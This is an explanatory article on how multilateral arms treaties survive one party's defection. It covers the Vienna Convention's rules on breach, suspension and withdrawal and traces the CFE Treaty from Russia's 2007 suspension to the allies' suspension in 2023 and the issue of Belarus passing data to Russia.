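# Partial breakdown of multilateral arms treaties after one party defects

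## How a treaty can end for one party and continue for the others

A multilateral arms treaty is an agreement among three or more states to limit or give up some kind of weapon, usually with data exchanges and inspections so that states can check on each other. A party defects when it stops carrying out the treaty, whether by cheating in secret, declaring a suspension or withdrawing, regardless of who was at fault. The remaining parties can then treat the whole agreement as finished or continue to limit themselves without the defector. The other members of the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which limited tanks, artillery, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, faced that choice when Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and again when it withdrew in 2023.

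Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, objected in *After Detection – What?* (1961) that the debate of his day was mostly about how to catch violators. Detection settles little, he argued, because a government considering cheating will also ask whether it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". A year earlier, in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he had listed four possible responses to a detected evasion: a reaction of world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, military steps to restore the position that country would have held without an agreement, and steps that go further. He expected little of world opinion, because he thought people would soon forget the violation, and he doubted that restoration would deter anyone. As Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question,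 “After Detection—What?”*, a cheat who expects the others merely to catch up has nothing to lose ("heads you lose, tails we're even"). Iklé therefore wanted a country to show in advance that it would respond to a violation by spending more on defence and risking a sharper arms competition.

Iklé was thinking mainly of a nuclear test ban in a world of two blocs, and a larger membership makes the problem harder. Roberts notes that one state's cheating may threaten only its neighbours. Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's, so a coalition to punish the violator may never form. The same indifference gives distant members little reason to drop their own limits, which matters a good deal for whether a treaty survives. Restoration also creates a legal problem that does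 not arise between two parties, because a state that rearms to match the violator breaks its promise to every partner that has kept the treaty.

Dunay (2023), in *After withdrawal, what?*, turned Iklé's question toward those partners, asking what a treaty means for the states that stay when the country it mainly served to limit no longer cooperates. He published the paper the day before the CFE members met in Vienna to discuss Russia's departure. The Netherlands, the treaty's depositary (the government that keeps the official record and circulates notices), had called the meeting. The members could end the treaty, leave it dormant or try to revive it, and Dunay thought the answer as "fudged" as it had been in Iklé's time. The legal part of the answer is more definite.

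### Violation, suspension and withdrawal

A state that violates a treaty remains a party to it, and no party's duties lapse automatically. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, agreed in the commentary to its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) that a breach, "however serious", does not automatically end a treaty, and that no state may simply allege a violation and declare the treaty over. Governments adopted a revised version of the drafts as the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which remains the main written law on how treaties end.

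While a treaty is suspended between parties, Article 72 of the Convention releases them from performing it toward each other. Their legal relations under it otherwise continue, and they must refrain from acts "tending to obstruct the resumption" of the treaty. This duty is stricter than the one in the 1966 draft, which would have forbidden only acts that tend to make resumption impossible. It is less clear how much the duty forbids. Destroying inspection records during a suspension plainly violates it. Building tanks above the old ceiling arguably does not, because the state can scrap them later and the release from performance would be worth very little if it could not build them.

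Withdrawal permanently ends a party's duties under a treaty. A party can withdraw under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the parties (Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties). If the treaty has no exit clause, a party can withdraw without everyone's consent only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice (Article 56). Once the withdrawal takes effect, the withdrawing party and the remaining parties no longer owe each other performance (Article 70(2)), but rights and legal situations that arose earlier survive. The remaining parties still owe one another the same duties as before.

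The name a government gives its step does not decide which of these it is. A state that stops performing a treaty without a valid ground has violated it, whatever it announces. Under Article 42(2), a suspension needs a basis in the treaty or in the Convention. Opinio Juris' *Russia “Suspends” Participation in Conventional Forces Treaty* therefore asked in 2007 what Russia's basis could be, since the CFE Treaty has a clause for withdrawal and Russia was not withdrawing. One possible reply is the maxim that whoever can do more can do less, so a state free to withdraw may also suspend. Robert Kolb, a professor of international law at Geneva, discusses this argument in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), but he adds that the suspending state must then meet the conditions for withdrawal, which makes the argument much less attractive.

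After any of these steps the treaty may partially survive, meaning that some or all of the remaining parties still perform some or all of their duties. In a general collapse, no party regards itself as bound any longer. Partial survival is the default under the Convention. Under Article 55, a multilateral treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force, unless its text provides otherwise. A few treaties do set a minimum, such as the Convention on the Political Rights of Women, which lapses if departures leave fewer than six parties. The International Law Commission saw no need for a general rule of that kind, since parties unhappy with the smaller membership can end the treaty together or leave one by one. A general collapse therefore requires further decisions by the remaining states.

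### Duties that a state can split and duties that it cannot

How much of a treaty can survive a defection depends on whether its obligations are divisible. The duty to send yearly figures on one's forces is divisible, because a state can stop sending them to the defector and continue sending them to everyone else. A ceiling of 1,000 tanks is indivisible, because a country that exceeds it in response to the defector also exceeds it toward every other party.

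Lawyers have a similar, older classification, which dates from the *Report on the Law of Treaties* (1957) by Gerald Fitzmaurice, the British jurist who served as the Commission's special rapporteur. A reciprocal treaty is in effect a set of two-way exchanges. For example, if one state denies diplomatic privileges to another's envoys, the injured state can deny them in return without affecting third countries. In an interdependent treaty, each party complies on the understanding that all the others do. In an integral treaty, each party's duty does not depend on whether the others comply, so a state must treat prisoners of war decently even if its enemy does not.

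A treaty that sets an arms ceiling is interdependent. Few governments would accept a limit of 1,000 tanks for its own sake. They accept it because their neighbours accept limits too, so one neighbour's breach weakens the bargain for everybody. Interdependence is different from indivisibility. The ban on genocide is as indivisible as a tank ceiling, since no state can observe it toward some parties only, but it does not depend on anyone else's compliance. Most arms treaties combine different classes of obligation, because pairs of states exchange inspections and data, while each state must observe the ceiling toward all the others at once.

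### What the Vienna Convention allows after a breach

Article 60 applies only to a *material* breach. Paragraph 3 defines this as a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not sanction, or as the breaking of any term that is "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose" of the agreement. The International Law Commission chose "material" over "fundamental" because a state may have joined largely on the strength of some ancillary provision. A refusal to admit inspectors could therefore qualify as well as a surplus of tanks. For a multilateral treaty, paragraph 2 then provides three remedies:

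- **(a)** The other parties, by unanimous agreement, may suspend the treaty in whole or in part, or terminate it. They may do this between themselves and the defaulting state only, or among all the parties.
- **(b)** A party "specially affected by the breach" may invoke it as a ground for suspending the treaty, in whole or in part, between itself and the defaulting state.
- **(c)** Any party except the defaulting state may invoke the breach as a ground for suspending the treaty, in whole or in part, "with respect to itself". The condition is that the treaty is of such a character that one party's material breach "radically changes the position of every party" as regards further performance.

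The Commission wrote (c) with disarmament treaties in mind and gave them as its example. It reasoned that, because the ceiling is indivisible, a state that wants to answer the violator's arming cannot drop its own limit toward the violator without also breaching its obligations to every other party. If it keeps the limit, it may be unable to protect itself. The Commission concluded that any party to such a treaty must be free to suspend it toward all the others without their prior agreement. It allowed only suspension, so no single state can terminate the treaty for the rest. Under paragraph 5 of the Article, a breach gives no ground for suspending rules that protect the human person in treaties of a humanitarian character. This exception matches Fitzmaurice's integral class.

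The condition in (c) easily fits a treaty that limits arms among neighbours. It is harder to apply to a worldwide treaty because, as Roberts observed about Iraq and North Korea, most members may barely notice a violation. The natural reading is that the condition depends on the character of the treaty rather than the damage in the particular case, and the Commission's choice of example supports that reading. But a government that wants to hold the others to their limits could still argue that a violation most members barely notice has not radically changed the position of every one of them.

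A state that invokes any of these grounds must follow Article 65. It must notify the other parties of the measure it proposes and its reasons, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, it may go ahead. If any party objects, the parties must seek a solution by the peaceful means in Article 33 of the UN Charter, such as negotiation or arbitration. If they have not found one after twelve months, Article 66 lets either side start a conciliation, but the conciliators' report is not binding. The Commission's own draft went no further than the Charter's means, and the Commission accepted that in a deadlock each government would have to judge the situation for itself and act in good faith. Customary law applies to states outside the Convention, such as the United States. In the Lieber Institute article, Kolb finds that it requires them to consult the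 other parties but not to follow the Convention's stricter procedure.

Under Article 45, a state can no longer invoke Article 60 or Article 62 if, knowing of a breach, it agrees that the treaty remains in force or behaves in a way that amounts to accepting this. Remaining parties that keep their limits for years in the hope that the defector will return may thus weaken their own later claim to release, unless they reserve their position in the meantime.

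### Five states and a tank ceiling

Suppose five states, A to E, each accept a ceiling of 1,000 tanks, send each other yearly figures and admit each other's inspectors. Their treaty has no clause on breach. E builds 1,500 tanks. A borders E, and D is far away.

If A, B, C and D all agree, paragraph (a) gives them the widest choice. They can suspend or end the treaty toward E alone. E then receives no more data and can no longer send inspectors, while the other four keep exchanging data and stay within the limit of 1,000 tanks each, because they still owe these obligations to one another. They can instead suspend or end the treaty among all five, which lifts every limit. But D, which has little to fear from E, can block either option by refusing.

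Under (b), A can act alone because the breach affects it most. It can stop sending data to E and turn away E's inspectors, but it still cannot build its 1,001st tank, because it owes compliance with the ceiling to B, C and D as well. A countermeasure, which means withholding a duty owed to a lawbreaking state to bring it back into compliance, has the same limit because it can be aimed only at E. Both measures are of little use to A, since E's inspectors were never the danger.

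Only (c) allows A to rearm without its partners' consent. A notifies the other four parties, including E, which may well object. It then waits three months, unless it can claim urgency, and suspends the treaty with respect to itself. It may then match E's 1,500 tanks. Because (c) permits partial suspension, A could suspend its ceiling and still send data to B, C and D and admit their inspectors. This would at least show them that its new tanks face E.

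B, C and D must still observe their ceilings toward each other, so the treaty can continue among the three. They cannot cite A's extra tanks as a new breach, because A acted lawfully, but each can invoke E's original breach under the same paragraph. B now has 500 more tanks on A's side to worry about as well as 500 more on E's. One violation can therefore lead to a series of separate, lawful decisions that leave no party bound by the treaty.

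Now let E leave by the treaty's withdrawal clause, give the notice it must give, wait until the notice expires and only then build its 1,500 tanks. A faces the same tanks across the same border. But E has broken nothing. It had a right to leave, and after the date of withdrawal it owed the others no ceiling. Paragraphs (a), (b) and (c) all require a material breach by a party, and the conduct of a state outside the treaty cannot be one. The odd result is that a cheat gives the remaining parties a quicker legal release than an honest leaver does. (If E had cheated for years before it left, the others could argue that the old breach still entitles them to suspend among themselves. The text of Article 60 does not settle the point.)

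A can also withdraw under the same clause, after its own notice period. All four can agree to suspend or end what remains of the treaty. Two or three of them can agree to suspend it among themselves under Article 58, but only if this does not affect the rights of the others, which is hardly possible with an indivisible ceiling.

That leaves Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances, the argument the United States used when it suspended the CFE Treaty in 2023. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must concern circumstances that existed when they made the treaty and that formed an essential basis of their consent. Its effect must be "radically to transform the extent of obligations still to be performed". A party cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused, and no party can use the Article against a boundary treaty. If the conditions are met, a party may terminate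 the treaty, withdraw from it or suspend it. The conditions are seldom met, and according to the Lieber Institute article, no international tribunal has found such a change since the Convention entered into force.

A would have trouble with at least two of the conditions. Parties that write a withdrawal clause have foreseen that someone may withdraw, though perhaps not that the one state they all feared would do so and then rearm. The extent of A's obligation is also still 1,000 tanks, although honouring it has become more dangerous. A would have to persuade the others that a much heavier burden amounts to a transformed obligation, and that E's membership was the reason they had all signed. The second claim is easy to believe for a treaty built around one powerful state, the kind Dunay had in mind, but weaker for a treaty whose members also fear each other.

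Drafters can deal with this in advance, since Article 60(4) preserves any treaty provisions that apply in the event of a breach. A release clause, for instance, lets a party exceed a limit by a stated procedure when another state exceeds it. The clause can also cover states that have left the treaty or never joined, to which Article 60 does not apply. The International Law Commission noted that some treaties had at least provided for changed circumstances, including the naval limitation treaties of Washington in 1922 and London in 1936.

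## The CFE Treaty without Russia, 2007 to 2022

The CFE Treaty allowed its members to withdraw but had no provision for suspension. When Russia stopped carrying out the treaty in December 2007 and called this a suspension, the other 29 parties had no agreed procedure to follow. They worked out a response in two stages, and it remained largely unchanged until Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

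### Ceilings, data and inspections

The members of NATO and of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the treaty in November 1990 to make a surprise attack or a large offensive in Europe much harder. It divided them into two groups and limited each group to the same amount of equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals: 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. NTI, an American non-profit that tracks arms treaties, lists further limits within these totals. A group could have only 16,500 of its tanks and 17,000 of its artillery pieces in active units and had to store the rest at designated sites. No country could hold more than about a third of the equipment in the whole area. Each government declared its share of the group's total as a national maximum, which it could change on 90 days' notice as long as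 the group stayed within that total.

The treaty also restricted where the parties could station the equipment. Graef's chapter in the 2024 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, describes four zones centred on Germany. One of them covered the "flanks", meaning Norway, Türkiye and the border areas of the Soviet Union. After the Soviet Union broke up, eight of its successor states divided its allowance among themselves. The flank boundary now ran through Russia and Ukraine, and the limits restricted where each could move its own troops. In 1996 the parties redrew the flank map in a supplementary agreement, the Flank Document, but did not change the numerical limits.

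Each party sent the others a detailed account of its forces every year and notified them of larger changes in between. Inspectors could visit declared sites up to a yearly quota, and the host had no right to refuse them. They could also request "challenge inspections" of other places. The parties discussed disputes in the Joint Consultative Group, a standing body in Vienna. By Graef's count the treaty contributed to the destruction of more than 70,000 pieces of equipment, though some estimates are nearer 50,000.

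By the late 1990s the Warsaw Pact no longer existed and some of its former members were joining NATO. In November 1999, at a summit in Istanbul, the parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the totals for each bloc with a national ceiling on each country's own equipment and a territorial ceiling on all equipment on its soil, including that of foreign forces. The adapted treaty also required the host's consent to any foreign deployment and, unlike the original, allowed new states to join. It could enter into force only when all 30 parties had ratified it. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia did so. Ukraine also ratified it but never deposited its ratification documents. NATO's members refused to ratify until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the same summit, so the 1990 treaty stayed in force.

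### Russia's case and the objections to it

On 14 July 2007 Russia gave 150 days' notice that it would suspend the treaty. Opinio Juris' *Russian Treaty Lawyers Work Lots of Overtime* lists the six complaints Moscow published with the decision, most of which concerned NATO's growth. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Slovakia had joined the alliance without changing their place in the treaty's groups. Moscow thought that too many parties now belonged to NATO and that the alliance had become an exclusive bloc within the treaty. It objected to American plans to station forces in Bulgaria and Romania. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had never joined the treaty, so the treaty did not limit what other countries could station there. Russia also complained that NATO governments had failed to ratify the adapted treaty, and that four central European states had not adjusted their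 territorial ceilings as promised in Istanbul.

At a special conference in June 2007, Russia asked for lower NATO ceilings to compensate for enlargement and for the adapted treaty to take effect soon, at least provisionally. None of its demands won full support. NATO's members repeated that Russia must first withdraw its forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia answered that the withdrawals were bilateral matters and that the allies had invented the link to the treaty. Russia had removed the equipment it had declared under the treaty from Moldova by the end of 2001 and had signed a withdrawal agreement with Georgia in 2006. But Russian troops and munitions remained in Moldova, and the dispute over a Russian base in Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia, was unresolved.

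The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) calls the enlargement complaint false because the ceilings applied to the treaty's western group and never to NATO. That is right about the text, but it hardly answers Russia's point that the groups no longer matched the alliances. A better reply is that in January 1999 NATO, including its first three eastern members, held fewer weapons in every class than the western group alone was allowed. The Baltic complaint was harder to dismiss. The three Baltic states and Slovenia said they would join the adapted treaty once it entered into force, but their allies were delaying its entry into force.

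Russia did not set out its full legal argument until a note of July 2008, which appears in the depositary's public record, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. Article XIX of the CFE Treaty lets a party withdraw on 150 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Russia relied on the maxim that the greater includes the lesser to claim that this right to withdraw included a right to suspend, on the same grounds and by the same procedure.

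Hollis (2007), an American specialist in treaty law, had weighed this argument a year earlier in *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation* and left the question open. He noted that suspension harms a treaty less than withdrawal does, so a body of law that values stable commitments should prefer it, but that the Vienna Convention treats the two in separate articles and nothing in it implies that one right contains the other. He also suggested a domestic motive. Russian law let the president suspend such a treaty at once in urgent cases but gave him no power to end it alone. This may explain the choice in July 2007, but it cannot explain why the suspension lasted almost sixteen years, since the lower house of parliament approved the suspension by 418 votes to 0.

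When Hollis wrote, no other party had openly challenged Russia's right to suspend the treaty. The United Kingdom and Romania objected on 11 December 2007, the day before the suspension took effect, and the United Kingdom reserved the right to treat it as an "unlawful, material breach". The United States objected six days later, arguing that neither the treaty nor customary law justified the suspension and that Russia's obligations "continue in force". In January 2008, Türkiye also reserved the right to call the suspension a material breach. Canada objected in February. The Czech Republic objected in May and added that the parties had not consented to any suspension.

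If the suspension was invalid, Russia had been in breach since 12 December 2007, and the other parties could turn to the remedies in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention. Their objections kept that option open while they carried on with the treaty, but none of them abandoned its ceilings.

### Four years of one-sided performance

On 12 December 2007 the Russian foreign ministry announced that it would no longer supply information or host inspections. It also said that it did not consider Russia bound by the treaty's ceilings, but had "no plans" for a "massive buildup". According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation*, the 22 NATO members in the treaty replied that they would not "respond in kind at this stage". They went ahead with the yearly data exchange that week without Russia. Until then Russia had hosted about 50 inspections a year. It now offered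 only a less precise report on its forces, which it sent to all members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the wider regional security body.

NATO's members continued to request inspections in Russia. The U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) reports that Russia had rejected 90 requests by the end of November 2010, 31 of them that year. The allies regularly protested in the Joint Consultative Group, where Russia still had a seat. They probably didn't expect Russia to admit their inspectors, but the refusals at least documented the breach.

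The allies also hoped for a deal, and offered to ratify the adapted treaty step by step while Russia completed its withdrawals. After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as states and kept forces there without Georgia's consent, which the treaty forbids. The Obama administration tried again in 2010, with seven bilateral meetings between June and December and six wider meetings that included the NATO members outside the treaty. By mid-2011 the talks had stalled because, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation*, Russia would not agree to the principle of host-country consent or resume compliance with the original treaty. Russian officials said the consent principle would oblige them to treat the two regions as Georgian territory.

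NATO's leaders had warned since April 2009 that a situation in which they carried out the treaty and Russia did not "cannot continue indefinitely". The situation lasted almost four years, during which Russia could read its neighbours' detailed force data while they received none from Russia under the treaty.

### The countermeasures of November 2011

On 22 November 2011 the United States announced in Vienna that it would no longer include Russia in the treaty's yearly data exchange, send it notifications or accept Russian inspections. The Dutch Treaty Database records statements on the same day from sixteen NATO members, including Germany, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. The Eurasia Daily Monitor's *US, NATO Acknowledge Russian Kill of CFE Treaty* reports that more allies followed by 29 November, when Georgia announced the same steps. Each ally made its own announcement under a decision they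 had taken together in Brussels.

The United States and the United Kingdom promised, in identical words, to continue performing their obligations toward all other parties, "including with respect to numerical limitations on conventional armaments and equipment". The Dutch government stopped performing the same three duties toward Russia and promised the other parties full performance, but did not specifically mention the numerical limits.

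These governments could withhold the three duties from Russia and still perform them for the other parties, but they could not lift the ceilings, which they kept, for Russia alone. The Netherlands, for example, could stop sending Russia its yearly figures and still send them to Ukraine and Kazakhstan, but tanks above its ceiling would have broken its promise to those two as well.

The measures were also mild. They were to last only as long as Russia failed to perform, and the British government wrote that it hoped to encourage Russia to return. The allies intended to tell Russia voluntarily about significant changes in their forces in Europe. Countermeasures typically have these features, and the United States later used that term for the allies' measures.

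Moldova was a small state with Russian troops unlawfully on its territory and no alliance to protect it. Its government stayed silent at both November meetings while Western diplomats tried to find out its position. On 13 December 2011, just before the yearly data exchange, it notified the depositary that it too would stop sending Russia information and notifications and would refuse Russian inspections. Like the United States, it promised to honour all its obligations toward "the non-defaulting State Parties".

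None of this brought Russia back. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2014) noted that Russia had not even challenged the measures. In 2013 a Russian deputy defence minister called the treaty a product of the Cold War and said Russia would never return to it. On 10 March 2015, a year after it annexed Crimea, Russia announced that it was leaving the Joint Consultative Group. The following month, however, a foreign ministry official stressed that Russia had suspended the treaty, not withdrawn from it. The treaty's regular business continued, and the parties held their fifth review conference in September 2016, chaired by Norway.

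### How much the ceilings cost NATO

Staying under a treaty limit shows restraint only if the state would otherwise have exceeded it. Whether it would have depends on slack, the gap between what the treaty allows a state and what the state holds or wants. The Arms Control Association's *NATO Entitlements, Holdings and Proposed National Ceilings (NCs)* (2000) gives figures for the alliance after the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland joined. The last column below is calculated from these figures.

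| Class | Western group's ceiling, 1990 | Allowed to NATO with the three new members | Held on 1 January 1999 | Share of allowance used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 22,664 | 16,540 | 73% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 35,039 | 25,185 | 72% |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 21,503 | 16,403 | 76% |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 7,532 | 4,587 | 61% |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 2,288 | 1,367 | 60% |

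NATO's members could have added about 6,100 tanks without breaking the treaty. In the talks on the adapted treaty, they proposed national ceilings that added up to 19,096 tanks. This would have cut their allowance by more than 3,500 tanks and still left it about 2,500 above what they held. Their offer to give up so much of the allowance suggests that they did not expect to need it.

These figures predate Russia's suspension by almost nine years, and a total for the alliance can hide a member that was close to its own limit. However, later figures for individual countries mostly show the same direction. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2016) reported that since 2009 Britain had halved its attack helicopters and cut its combat aircraft by 37 per cent and its tanks by 23 per cent. Türkiye's declared artillery fell from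 3,208 pieces to 2,807 in the ministry's 2017 edition. The number of American tanks in Europe rose after Russia seized Crimea, from 9 in 2014 to 61 in 2015 and 108 in 2016. The UK Ministry of Defence (2015) attributed the first increase to reinforcing NATO operations. The total increase of 99 tanks is still tiny compared with the allowance left unused in 1999.

American compliance reports support this account. The State Department certified every NATO party as compliant for 2010. For 2017, 2018 and 2019, it certified every party except Armenia, Azerbaijan and Russia. Because the United States was judging itself and its allies, these certifications deserve less weight than the raw numbers. In its 2023 withdrawal notice, Russia maintained that NATO's growth had led to repeated "circumvention or excess" of the group limits. Whether that complaint is valid depends on which group the new members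 belong to.

The ceilings therefore probably restrained NATO very little between 2007 and 2022. Its members had been shrinking their forces for other reasons, and for most of the period they would likely have held about as many tanks without a treaty. By complying, they gave Russia data and access until November 2011 without getting either in return. They also gave up the freedom to build above the ceilings quickly, though few seem to have wanted it before 2022. Public interest in the figures was low. In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence asked whether anyone objected to the end of its yearly tables. Nobody replied, according to its *External Consultation on the Cessation of Vehicles & Aircraft Holdings* (2017), and the ministry stopped publishing the tables.

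### Inspections and breaches among the remaining parties

The inspections that the remaining parties carried out on each other are better evidence that the treaty still functioned. State Department counts for the first eleven months of 2010 show 40 American and allied inspections in four former Soviet states: 5 in Armenia, 4 in Azerbaijan, 10 in Belarus and 21 in Ukraine. Russia alone had once received roughly 50 a year. Thirteen of the 40 were paid inspections beyond the quota, and governments would probably not have paid for extra visits only to keep up appearances. The allies also made five visits in Ukraine under bilateral agreements that used the treaty's procedures. These counts predate the countermeasures of 2011, but those did not affect inspections among the remaining parties, and the United States was still reporting full performance toward those parties in 2014.

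Ukraine's record looks more like restraint than NATO's does. In January 2008, just after Russia's suspension, Ukraine had 33 more artillery pieces in active units in one zone than its limit allowed. It cut the excess to nine a year later and to one by January 2010. The reduction was small, and Ukraine could make it by moving guns out of active units, but it was moving toward compliance after Russia had stopped reporting. Ukraine was also not on the American list of uncertified countries for 2017 to 2019, when it had been fighting in the east of the country for years.

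Azerbaijan exceeded its treaty limits from 1995 to 2000 and again from January 2007. The second breach began eleven months before Russia's suspension took effect, so the suspension cannot have caused it. Azerbaijan's own data for January 2010 showed that it was over its limits by more than 160 tanks and about 140 artillery pieces. By January 2018 it reported 1,135 excess items and had no plans to reduce them, according to USC Dornsife (2020), part of the University of Southern California. Azerbaijan cited its conflict with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region of Azerbaijan that Armenian forces then held, and argued that it could not carry out some of its obligations while part of its territory was occupied.

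Armenia's declared totals were mostly within its limits but left out the equipment of the Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. The State Department also suspected Armenia of not reporting weapons it had received from Russia. In May 2019 Armenia reported scrapping 21 surplus armoured vehicles. Caucasus Watch's *US State Department* quotes the American finding that Armenia still exceeded its limit for armoured infantry fighting vehicles that year.

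The State Department judged that these breaches did not matter militarily to NATO but might matter to Armenia and Azerbaijan. The other parties' response was correspondingly weak. They raised the excess holdings in Vienna and in bilateral talks, and in October 2010 Belgium, speaking for the European Union, expressed concern about arms exports to Azerbaijan. Azerbaijan replied that it had a right to prepare its defence. It exceeded its ceilings but continued to declare what it held, whereas Russia withheld its figures, so nobody could check its assurance that it expected no increase above the treaty's limits. Openness about numbers evidently did not stop Armenia and Azerbaijan, which expected to fight each other, from building up their arms.

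Greece and Türkiye were the NATO members most likely to need the treaty as protection from each other, but the public record contains little sign that they valued it for that purpose. When both ratified in July 1992, Türkiye declared that the treaty did not change the demilitarised status of the eastern Aegean islands, and Greece reaffirmed its own reading of the older peace treaties. Greece objected to the Turkish declaration a year later. Both governments wanted to keep the treaty from affecting their claims about the islands, but this does not show that they relied on each other's tank ceilings. In its 2024 notice of suspension, the closest thing to direct evidence, Türkiye insisted that the need for numerical limits and the flank regime "continues", but it referred to the balance in Europe as a whole and did not mention Greece. *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (Simonet, 2025) explains that the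 flank limits were meant to prevent regional concentrations of forces in northern Europe, the eastern Balkans and the Caucasus, so Russia alone gave Türkiye ample reason to value them.

### What Russia lost and what it kept

After November 2011 Russia received no treaty data or notifications from NATO's members, Georgia or Moldova and could not inspect their forces. It could manage without these because it had other sources of information. Until 2022 it took part in the exchange of less detailed military data among OSCE states under the Vienna Document, a separate political agreement. The allies had also promised to tell Russia about significant changes to their forces. Belarus, Russia's close ally, remained a full party to the treaty and still received all the data and notifications, which it could pass to Russia. This weakness troubled Poland by 2023.

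Russia's larger loss was probably political. It had suspended the treaty to obtain the adapted version, lower NATO ceilings, an end to its flank limits and the inclusion of the Baltic states, but it obtained none of these by agreement. The Baltic states remained outside the treaty, which Russia had complained about in 2007, so whatever NATO stationed there did not count against any CFE ceiling.

In return, Russia escaped about 50 foreign inspections a year and, in its own view, all limits on the number and location of its weapons. It moved a considerable amount of equipment into Abkhazia and South Ossetia without the notifications the treaty required. Every NATO party remained legally bound by its ceilings. So did Ukraine, which according to Graef stopped implementing the treaty only when the full-scale invasion began in February 2022. NATO's ceilings benefited Russia less than they appear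 to on paper, because the alliance was so far below them, but Russia no longer gave anything in exchange.

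## How the remaining CFE parties stopped, 2023 to 2025

NATO's members kept carrying out the CFE Treaty toward each other and most of its other parties for twenty months after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. On 7 November 2023, the day Russia's formal withdrawal took effect, they announced that they would stop. NATO's governing council declared that a situation in which the allies "abide by the Treaty, while Russia does not, would be unsustainable", although the allies had been in that situation since December 2007.

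### Russia's withdrawal and NATO's answer

President Putin began the domestic procedure for withdrawal on 10 May 2023. Both houses of parliament approved it within two weeks, and on 9 June Russia gave the 150 days' notice the treaty requires. In the notice, which the Dutch Treaty Database reproduces, Russia repeated its 2007 complaints about NATO's enlargement and the unratified adapted treaty. It also complained of arms transfers, which Graef notes presumably meant deliveries to Ukraine. The "last straw" was that Finland had joined NATO and Sweden was about to. Neither country belonged to the treaty, so the treaty did not limit what NATO could station there.

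The withdrawal made little practical difference, since Russia had not considered itself bound for almost sixteen years. Giveh and Kimball (2023), in *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty*, expected it to have no effect on Russia's military posture. The legal effect was larger because Russia no longer had any obligations under the treaty. Until that November, the allies could treat Russia as a party in breach, and they had aimed their 2011 countermeasures at bringing it back into compliance. Sergey Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, told the other parties at their conference on 29 June that Russia would not reverse its decision. He added that "the entire blame" would fall on the United States and its allies if the treaty later ceased to be in force.

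NATO officially cited both Russia's withdrawal from the treaty and its war against Ukraine. The White House added the military argument that suspension would remove restrictions on the allies' "planning, deployments, and exercises". It said it was unacceptable for the treaty to constrain the allies but not Russia, which had the largest armed forces in Europe and was using them against another party to the treaty.

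### Belarus and the problem of leakage

A month later, in Just Security's *The CFE Treaty’s Demise and the OSCE*, Alexander Graef and Gabriela Hernández doubted that the official reason was the decisive one. Russia had been outside the treaty in practice for more than fifteen years, and the allies had tolerated this. Graef and Hernández called Belarus "the real problem".

Belarus had assisted the Russian forces that invaded Ukraine, but it was still a full party to the treaty, so NATO's members still owed it their yearly force data and notifications. Belarus had long been suspected of passing all of this to Russia. That would be leakage, in which information or goods that the remaining parties share reach the defector through one of them. No public evidence proves that it happened, but the allies had to plan for it. They could tolerate the risk in peacetime, partly because Russia also received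 less detailed figures under the Vienna Document. During the war, however, the data could show, for example, how much equipment a neighbour of Ukraine had given away and how much it had left.

In June 2022 Belarus announced that it was ready to resume verification, which meant it could ask to inspect bases on NATO territory. NATO governments could then either admit inspectors from a country that was helping Russia fight its war, or turn them away and risk breaking the treaty themselves.

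The Czech Republic acted first. According to a Belarusian state account, Soyuz.by's *Belarusian parliament approves bill on suspension of CFE Treaty*, it notified Belarus in August 2022 through the OSCE's communications network that it was suspending its obligations. The Polish cabinet followed on 21 March 2023, using the same method as in 2011. Its decision listed the provisions Poland would no longer carry out toward Belarus, including Article XIII on information and Article XIV on inspections, but not Article IV, which contains the ceilings.

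The legal case for withholding treaty duties from Belarus was weaker than the case for withholding them from Russia in 2011. Russia was then refusing to perform the same duties that the allies withheld from it, whereas Belarus said it was keeping within its limits and sending its data on time. Poland based its decision on Belarus's part in the aggression against Ukraine. The depositary's record contains no notice of these steps from Poland or the Czech Republic.

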